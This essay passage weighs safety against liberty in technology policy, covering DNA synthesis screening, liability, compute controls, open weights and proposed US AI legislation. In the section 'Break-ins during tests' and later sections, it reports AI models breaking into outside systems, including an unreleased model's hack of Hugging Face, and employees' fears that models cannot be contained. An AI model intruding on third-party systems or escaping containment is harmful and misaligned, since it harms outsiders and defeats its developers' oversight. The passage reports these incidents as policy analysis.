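In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks how people can supply enough safety without causing stagnation. He thinks markets supply safety well when a product quickly and visibly harms the people who buy it. For example, the de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner. After three of them crashed, sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build much safer planes.

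Markets do worse when the harm is slow, hard to see or spread over many people. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. These were safer for the buyer but damaged the ozone layer, and scientists took decades to work that out. Governments then agreed to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. The largest CFC manufacturer, Du Pont, supported the phase-out after some hesitation, partly because it had been looking for substitutes for more than a decade and expected to sell them.

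Nielsen wants safety and technological power to grow together, which he calls "coceleration". He admits that nobody has a detailed plan for this, but points out that people have often solved such problems in ways that few predicted. He also expects someone to discover "recipes for ruin" one day, instructions that an ordinary person could follow cheaply to cause a catastrophe. Some might work no matter what defences people had built.

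### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a version of Bostrom's differential technological development that mostly speeds up protective technologies instead of delaying dangerous ones. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to build technologies that are better at protecting than at destroying, and that work without anyone having to trust whoever is in charge.

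Buterin argues for each part of the name by imagining the approach without it. If people speed up every technology, attacking may become so easy that someone takes permanent power by offering protection. If defence depends on a central authority, that authority may itself be dangerous. He suggests that government-funded research may have caused Covid, a claim that is still disputed, and complains that the World Health Organization took years to accept that the virus spreads through the air. And if people try to halt progress, whoever cheats gets ahead.

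Buterin wants clean air and vaccines with published designs that any modern medical facility could make within weeks. For computers, he favours formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified, and sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it can't damage the rest of the machine. A secure program protects its users whoever the attacker is, so nobody has to monitor them to identify attackers. Buterin thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, because people then have less need for a strong ruler to protect them.

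Companies have little reason to supply clean air or free vaccine designs, since people who don't pay benefit too. Buterin has worked on one remedy, quadratic funding, in which a project that receives donations *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on gets a total of (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)². If a hundred people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, of which a matching fund pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the fund adds nothing. The matching money therefore goes to projects with broad support, without an official choosing them. Buterin concedes that this can become a popularity contest that neglects obscure but essential work. Someone could also collect the $9,900 by donating to their own project from a hundred fake accounts, so the fund has to check who the donors are, and they lose some privacy.

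Some investors are already interested in defensive acceleration. The startup incubator Entrepreneur First set up a programme inspired by it, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that people should pay at least as much attention to how AI could improve biological defences as to how it threatens them.

The main weakness of this approach is that attack may be easier than defence. Filters have to work in every crowded building because an attacker can choose one that has none. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who study AI policy, have similar doubts about defending against advanced AI. The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, before people have built the defences. He answers that people might then also need liability rules and, if those weren't enough,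 a temporary slowdown.

### How DNA screening works

Until defences are ready, a government can put a narrow check at a chokepoint, a step that almost every attacker has to pass through. For many engineered pathogens, that step is obtaining synthetic DNA. Companies that belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium make about 80 percent of it, Nielsen reports, and they have screened orders voluntarily for years. The process is roughly as follows:

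1. The customer submits a sequence and proves who she is.
2. Software compares the sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens.
3. If part of the order resembles one of them, an expert examines it and checks whether the customer has permission to use it.
4. The company either makes the DNA or refuses and reports the order to the police.
5. It keeps a record of the order.

SecureDNA, a project to build a better system for screening DNA orders, describes several problems with current screening. Many harmless sequences resemble dangerous ones, so experts spend their time reviewing legitimate orders, and the cost has led some suppliers not to screen at all. With a desktop synthesizer, there is no expert to review a match. The database of dangerous sequences is also public, so adding a new threat to it shows attackers what to look for.

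Its solution to the false alarms is to look for only a few essential pieces of each pathogen. An attacker needs all the essential pieces, so blocking a few is enough, and the designers can choose ones that harmless organisms lack. The screening then delays fewer biologists and catches just as much.

Cryptography can keep both the order and the list of dangerous sequences secret. Suppose software turns each piece of DNA into a number, and a dangerous piece becomes 4. After each calculation we keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Real systems use vastly larger numbers, but the steps are similar:

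1. The customer's machine picks a random secret number, say 3, and calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves 18. It sends the 18 to two key-holders.
2. The key-holders have secret numbers 2 and 3. The first calculates 18², which leaves 2, and the second calculates 18³, which leaves 13.
3. The machine multiplies their answers to get 26, which leaves 3. It then removes its own secret by calculating 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12. (The power 4 undoes the power 3 because 3 × 4 = 12, and powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps.)
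4. The machine asks whether 12 is in the database. The database contains 12 because its makers put the dangerous piece through both keys in advance: 4⁵ = 1,024, which also leaves 12. The machine refuses the job.

The key-holders saw only the number 18, which could have come from almost any piece of DNA because the machine's secret was random. The database received only the number 12, and the customer never saw the list. She could try to discover what is on it by submitting repeated guesses, but the key-holders can limit how many she makes. If she orders from a company instead of using her own machine, the company still has to know the sequence to make it, so the sequence is hidden only from the screening service.

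### When the chokepoint disappears

The American screening policy of November 2026 takes effect in stages over 340 days. The biologist Drew Endy, whom 王 quotes, calls the change from voluntary to compulsory screening real progress. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or replace older synthesizers, which would otherwise escape screening. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to buyers without federal funding. Screening could spread abroad even without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt it to keep their American customers, but also warns of regulatory capture.

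Screening works only while attackers need a supplier or a commercial machine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that technical barriers are falling faster than governments can respond. If people could build a good synthesizer from ordinary parts, screening would delay almost no one except honest customers.

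AI is also making it easier to design sequences that screening software doesn't recognise. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes an early response from Google DeepMind, SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A supplier could then tell that an unfamiliar sequence came from a tool with safeguards. An attacker would use a tool that leaves no mark, so the method may be more useful for clearing legitimate orders than for catching dangerous ones.

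### Monitors that keep no records

Nielsen asks whether monitoring could be strong enough to prevent catastrophes and still respect liberal values. He calls such monitoring "Provably Beneficial Surveillance" and regards it as a last resort. It would build on search warrants and the separation of powers, and use cryptography to further limit what officials can learn.

The simplest way to limit a monitor is to give it no memory. A synthesizer could check each job, print or refuse it, and then erase the sequence. Unlike the NSA's telephone program, this would leave officials nothing to search. But a monitor without memory can't detect someone who buys short pieces from several suppliers over a year, which is what Esvelt fears. It also can't help trace an outbreak to its source.

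Nielsen describes a compromise in which suppliers keep encrypted records that they can't read themselves. If a new pathogen appeared, investigators could check whether it matched any order, and if it did, an independent authority would release the key that identified the buyer. This keeps some of the safety that erasing the records would lose, but customers have to trust whoever holds the key. Better cryptography therefore reduces the trade-off between privacy and safety but doesn't remove it.

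The guarantees also depend on who runs the system. In the example with the two key-holders, neither can test a suspected sequence alone, but if both work for the same ministry, they can share their keys and test whatever they like. Nielsen adds that someone with a gun can force people to hand over their keys. A government could also add a harmless sequence that it wanted to suppress to a secret list, and a biologist whose job was blocked would have no way of knowing. In Pettit's terms, she would be dominated unless independent auditors could inspect the list and hear her appeal. But every auditor is another person who might leak or misuse the list. After anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation.

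Buterin would accept a slowdown if AI became too dangerous, but he proposes a different kind of limit on the power to enforce it. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week. The permit would apply to every chip at once, so the bodies couldn't single out a company they disliked or exempt an army they favoured. They could still misuse their power by shutting everyone down. Buterin calls the scheme a stopgap, since what needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

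### Liability with compulsory insurance

Liability restricts people less than licensing does, because they can act without permission as long as they pay for the harm they cause. But it fails when they can't pay. If a laboratory with $50 million in assets had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion outbreak, filters that halved that chance would prevent an average of $5 million in harm a year. Liability wouldn't persuade the laboratory to spend $1 million a year on them, because it could lose at most its $50 million, so the filters would reduce its own expected losses by only $25,000 a year.

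Now suppose the law requires the laboratory to carry $5 billion of insurance. Before the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $5 million a year without the filters and $2.5 million with them, so the laboratory buys them. Any cover above $2 billion would make the filters worthwhile. If the laboratory found a cheaper precaution that worked as well, it could use that instead, which a rule requiring filters might not allow.

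The insurer has to check that the filters are running, so the laboratory gets a private inspector instead of a public one. The laboratory can change insurers if there are several, but a sole insurer's judgement may be as hard to escape as a regulator's. Some small laboratories couldn't afford the premium and would have to close. A court also has to know who caused an outbreak before it can award damages, which gives a careless laboratory a reason to hide a leak. Encrypted records of DNA orders would help identify the source if the pathogen were synthetic.

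For AI, Buterin would make users liable first, because they decide what a system does and because holding them liable puts less pressure on companies to monitor their customers. But many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would also consider holding developers liable, along with the companies that offer AI as a service. He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a disaster, since this would give owners a reason to improve their security. He warns against spreading liability too widely, because fear of lawsuits would discourage small inventors.

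### Are ordinary liberal institutions enough?

In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib say they think familiar tools such as taxes, liability and public spending on defence will remain the best way to govern, even in a future of advanced AI and space settlement. They define liberalism as market economies governed democratically. They compare people who expect disaster without radical change to Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial capitalism but, in their view, failed to foresee how markets and elections would correct them.

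Goldstein and Salib favor markets partly because prices reflect what millions of people know and want, including much that they couldn't explain to a central planner, however intelligent. Markets also direct goods to the people who will pay most for them, and they reward invention. Externalities are an exception, which Goldstein and Salib treat as failures to bargain. If everyone who breathed a factory's smoke could easily negotiate with its owner, they would agree on the right amount of pollution. AI could make negotiating much easier. It could also make harms easier to measure, so that governments could set more accurate taxes where bargaining still failed.

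Democracy gives leaders a reason to supply public goods. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. A dictator who depends on 1,000 generals and officials can give them $1 million each. An elected leader who needs 5 million votes could give each supporter only $200, so she would do better to spend the money on a vaccine programme that is worth $500 to each person.

Goldstein and Salib also think democracy makes revolution less likely. When the rich fear an uprising, they may promise to share their wealth and later break the promise, but it is hard to break once poor people can vote. Elections and rights help people with different values to compromise. Above all, voters can correct mistakes by removing the government when they can tell that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best.

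Goldstein and Salib use a similar argument against fears of lock-in. Finnveden and his colleagues assumed an institution with unchallenged economic and military power, and no such institution has ever existed. Separated powers, regular elections and individual rights make it harder to create one. That is a good reason to protect those safeguards, but the argument is less reassuring if a government has already started to dismantle them.

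Goldstein and Salib reject radical new institutions but accept that existing ones may need updating, "perhaps radically". For example, if AIs could vote, someone might buy an election by making millions of copies of an AI that shared his views. They suggest limiting AIs' total share of the vote or excluding AIs that merely do what their owners want. Whether a constitution with such rules would be new or adapted depends partly on how those terms are defined.

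### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Goldstein and Salib say very little about harms that leave nobody able to learn from them. Suppose a policy makes people richer but adds a 2 percent chance of extinction each year. There is a 67 percent chance that twenty years pass without extinction. Voters would see only the benefits until extinction happened, so they might keep re-electing the government responsible, and afterwards nobody would be left to vote it out.

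Goldstein and Salib's treatment of externalities has a similar gap. They argue that a harm almost never affects everyone, and give the example of a car crash, which is local. An engineered pandemic would not be local, and a laboratory could never get the consent of everyone at risk, however easy negotiating becomes. They mention Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis only to suggest that leaders would have more reason to share wealth with citizens who could obtain powerful weapons. Shared wealth might satisfy people who want money, but not someone who wants to destroy civilization.

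The argument about public goods is stronger. An elected leader has good reason to pay for vaccines and clean air if voters want protection before a disaster happens. Whether they do depends on how well they understand the danger, and each country may still hope that others will pay.

None of this shows that an illiberal government would do better. Goldstein and Salib imagine a group that seizes power and has a 20 percent chance of achieving half of the best possible future, for an expected value of 10 percent. They compare it with a liberal society that is certain to achieve 45 percent of that future. Even if the liberal society might destroy itself and achieve nothing, it would have the higher expected value as long as its chance of survival was above 22 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a high risk of catastrophe isn't enough to justify authoritarian rule, and why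 its supporters also have to show that it would probably work.

Liberal societies can also act before a disaster. After warnings from scientists, governments agreed to phase out CFCs before the worst damage to the ozone layer, and biologists paused their riskiest DNA experiments before anyone was hurt. A democracy can also respond to warnings by introducing screening and compulsory insurance, without becoming a different kind of state. These measures wouldn't help against a technology that nobody recognised as dangerous until it had killed everyone, but other institutions probably wouldn't either.

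## What does the dispute over advanced AI show about the trade-off?

Many of the people who build advanced AI warn about its possible dangers. They and their critics disagree about what to restrict and who should enforce the restrictions. Much of that disagreement is about whether AI or the power needed to control it is the greater threat to freedom.

### Break-ins during tests

In 2026 several AI systems broke into computers belonging to third parties. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in September that its models had entered real outside systems in four incidents during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. According to the magazine Information Age, the Australian government didn't hear about it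 until September. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models were also responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download.

These break-ins are clear examples of externalities. The companies developed and tested their systems for their own purposes, and outsiders who had not consented suffered the intrusions. Because an intrusion is a form of interference, a rule requiring companies to contain their models properly would protect outsiders' freedom as well as their safety. The companies would lose little except the freedom to test carelessly. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for Congress to add containment rules to its main AI safety bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

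Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, so the breach is weak evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. It is better evidence that liability isn't enough, because a victim who hears nothing about a breach for three months can't sue in that time.

### An off switch

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of extinction from AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they argue that companies may soon build superintelligence without knowing how to control it, and that this would probably cause human extinction. They want countries to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical and legal means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work everywhere. They think the world should then use it to halt work on the most capable systems until researchers have good reason to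 believe they can continue safely. This could take decades. Whether such a long delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the risk, as in Jones's calculations.

They rate four possible futures by how much of each danger would remain.

| Approach | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American government project to build AI first and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
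| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Still, Barnett and Scher give a halt the same risk of lock-in as light regulation. They claim only that the other approaches are no better in this respect and more dangerous in others, not that a halt would make a lasting tyranny unlikely.

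Opponents of a halt to AI development think it would carry a catastrophic risk of its own. They argue that whoever enforced it would control a resource that economies and armies depend on, perhaps for decades, and could use that control to stay in power for good. This danger is greater now because democracy is weakening in many countries. If the resulting tyranny caused enough suffering, it could be worse than extinction.

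Supporters of a halt can answer that it would also keep a would-be tyrant from replacing disobedient soldiers and officials with AI. But it would do so only if it bound the people who enforce it. A government that stopped everyone else's research and secretly continued its own would have both the AI and the means to prevent anyone from catching up.

### Control of computing power

A halt would probably depend on controlling computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why it is easier to control than data and algorithms, which people can copy. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Officials can count chips and keep them from particular buyers, and only a few companies can make them. Governments could keep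 a register of chips, require cloud companies to report large training runs, or require several parties to approve a risky run. The researchers disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable.

The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 32,000 chips would need about three months to reach that number. The rule would not affect a student with a few chips. But suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for the same result every year. After ten years, 31 chips could train an equally capable model in the same three months. A government that still wanted to prevent this would have to monitor universities and small businesses, so maintaining the same level of safety would require restricting freedom more over time.

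Sastry and colleagues warn about this problem and about small, specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. They also warn that controls on compute could invade people's privacy, leak commercial or strategic secrets, and concentrate power. To limit these harms, they would exempt small-scale computing, review the controls regularly, and use them only where waiting for harm would be too risky. These limits are sensible, and exempting small-scale computing protects most people's freedom. But the limits may not last, because better algorithms could eventually make the exempt machines dangerous.

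A government can guard uranium, to which AI chips are often compared, without monitoring anyone who uses the electricity made from it. Chips have far more uses, and an inspector may have to look at what customers are computing to tell a dangerous job from a harmless one. Sastry and colleagues call for research on ways to monitor chips without exposing what customers are computing. Until someone finds a reliable method, strict control of chips will reduce the privacy of many people doing nothing dangerous.

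Some researchers also wanted governments to require companies to get a licence before training leading models. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, helped run two workshops on this idea in 2023. The organisers concluded that licensing wasn't feasible, at least at that time.

### Dynamism, resilience and liberty

In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) borrows Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism, a world of constant discovery and competition, and stasis, which values stability and control (*The Future and Its Enemies*, 1998). Toner thinks people who work on AI safety favour stasis too often, for instance when they assume that fewer AI projects would be better. She says Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world is probably her least favourite paper on existential risk.

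But she also thinks AI could end dynamism by killing or disempowering people, or by helping a few of them seize power. Preventing a disaster by massively concentrating power would therefore not count as success. She prefers measures such as transparency, protection for whistleblowers, independent audits and defensive technology, which help many people notice and correct mistakes.

Toner admits that she doesn't really have solutions. If an audit found that a model could help someone make a pandemic virus, somebody would need the authority to stop its release, and her approach doesn't settle who that should be. She replies to defenders of Bostrom that many dangerous technologies are not pure "black balls", because the harm they do depends on the society that uses them. That is a good reason not to treat every danger as extreme, though she thinks humanity is probably doomed anyway if it faces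 one that is.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They recommend resilience, which includes putting defences close to where harm would occur. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so an email filter or a bank is often better placed to stop the fraud. They also argue that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and make society more fragile, since everyone would depend on those companies' defences.

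Wildavsky accepted that resilience doesn't help against a mistake people can't recover from. Mills's sources describe the newest unreleased models as difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, which is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism. They could answer that a test computer with an accidental internet connection is an ordinary security failure that companies can fix in the usual ways. Their view will gain support if break-ins become rare once companies improve their security, and Barnett and Scher's will if more capable models keep getting out anyway.

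Arena's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, a March 2025 essay, makes a more libertarian case. It warns that regulation would delay or outlaw many of AI's benefits for law-abiding people, while criminals would ignore it. One example is a drug made for a single patient, which no ordinary clinical trial could test. Like Goldstein and Salib, the essay calls for adapting existing institutions, but it puts more emphasis on how badly they now work. It rejects an economy based on "preemptive safety", though it accepts that AI will need some guardrails.

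The argument about criminals is weaker than it looks because most criminals can't build an advanced model and have to use a company's. A rule for companies can therefore stop a criminal who doesn't intend to obey it, just as DNA screening can. The break-ins of 2026 also came from the systems of lawful companies.

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". He also called AI-assisted research on biological weapons a real threat. Both can be true, but reacting to threats has the same limit as relying on resilience.

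### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. If a company publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model privately and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. The company can't take the weights back once people have copied them.

Open weights give researchers, small businesses and ordinary users the freedom to use and study a model without asking its maker. They also reduce domination, because a company can't monitor or cut off someone who runs her own copy. Toner values open models because many people can test and improve them, although she wants some precautionary "friction" before anyone releases the most advanced ones. Barnett and Scher think publishing highly capable models would greatly increase the risk of biological attacks.

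Safety and freedom conflict when an AI model can substantially help someone cause mass death. If the model's weights are published, a virologist and an attacker can download the same file, and nobody can check what either does with it. For a model whose worst likely use is writing spam, a ban on publishing the weights would take away a lot of freedom for very little safety. The conflict also depends on what else an attacker needs. Publishing the weights is less dangerous if he still has to order DNA from a company that screens its customers.

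One country may not be able to trade freedom for safety on its own. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. If the United States banned open releases, American developers would lose the freedom to publish, but attackers could still download the Chinese model.

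A delay would restrict people less than a ban. Suppose a company gives hospitals and security teams a new model three months before publishing its weights. If they can fix the weaknesses it reveals in that time, everyone else loses three months of access and the public is much safer. But if the defence takes longer, such as a vaccine that takes two years to develop, the company faces a harder choice between extending the delay and publishing the weights before the vaccine is ready.

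### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI are considering whether to stop releasing their most advanced models. Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. One proposal is to keep future models inside the companies, which could still sell products in fields such as science and mathematics. Others at the companies favor stopping the training of new models.

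The public loses nothing if freedom means only non-interference, since nobody has a right to buy something its maker doesn't want to sell, but everyone outside the company may lose a great deal if freedom means non-domination. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years. The proof harmed nobody, but a similar lead in hacking could let a company break into other people's systems with little fear that they could stop it. Outsiders would then depend on its executives' restraint, and some employees told Mills they fear those executives will put profit before safety.

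Keeping a model internal stops outsiders from misusing it, but it doesn't stop insiders from doing so or the model from escaping. The models behind the Hugging Face hack were unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The public could therefore lose access to the best AI and still face much of the danger.

Outside inspection would help with both problems. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The bill would also require the very largest to let independent verifiers examine how they use their models internally. The companies would lose some secrecy, while everyone else would be safer and depend less on the companies' restraint. But inspectors might leak the models' weights, and a government that learned what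 a model could do might want to take it over.

### The legal test for blocking a model

Two proposals in Washington define the danger in similar terms but give different people the power to act on it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out its terms. The second is a confidential draft by Anthropic that Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft.

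| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Harm that counts | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| When a court gets involved | After the order, if the developer challenges it | Before the order |
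| Who can evaluate models | Organisations with a government licence | Organisations that register |

Both proposals also require the danger to be imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only after a new finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order.

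Hashim objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft would make a dangerous model very hard to stop. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it. A defender could reply that the department must prove that harm to win. Anthropic called the draft's contents "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The company has since promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws.

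Which test is better depends partly on how large a disaster people have in mind. As an invented example, suppose a court takes 30 days to decide, and blocking a model for that time costs its developer and users $300 million. Suppose also that a dangerous model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a disaster in those 30 days. If the disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million, so it is better to wait for the court even if officials are certain that the model is dangerous. If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, so officials should block the model first even if they are right only 1 time in 30. Both proposals apply the same test in either case.

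The calculation also assumes that officials are honest. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself because a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. A Secretary who could block models might threaten a company for political reasons, and a block would also cut off the company's users. The FRONTIER Act limits this danger by requiring the Secretary to give reasons for each order, say what the developer must do to have it lifted, and send it to Congress. The developer could also contest an order, unlike the people whose telephone records the NSA collected, but it could lose weeks of business before it won.

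Safety and freedom conflict in this case because officials must sometimes act before anyone knows whether they are right. Better procedures could reduce the conflict. For example, an emergency order might expire after a week unless a judge extended it. The public would have protection while the judge considered the evidence, and a mistaken or malicious order would cost $70 million instead of $300 million.

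Neither proposal is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in a House committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Audits without a licence

For now, the American government relies mainly on voluntary commitments from the largest companies. In September 2026 the White House announced an accord with the AI industry, and the vice president said the administration preferred working with companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December officials and the companies set their first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside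 safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January.

The accord barely limits the companies' freedom. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that it is nonbinding, and nobody needs a licence to build a model. How much safety it adds depends on the auditors. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, warned that under Anthropic's draft, unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The same could happen under the accord if the companies can choose their own auditors.

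The FRONTIER Act would license the verifiers instead of the developers. A large developer would have to register and pay a fee, but wouldn't need officials' approval before training a model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours this arrangement because it uses private expertise and limits government intervention to cases where a catastrophe is imminent. A verifier that approved everything could lose its licence, which would make audits more demanding without requiring developers to ask permission. But the officials who grant the licences would decide whose judgement counts, and the companies would have a strong incentive to lobby them.
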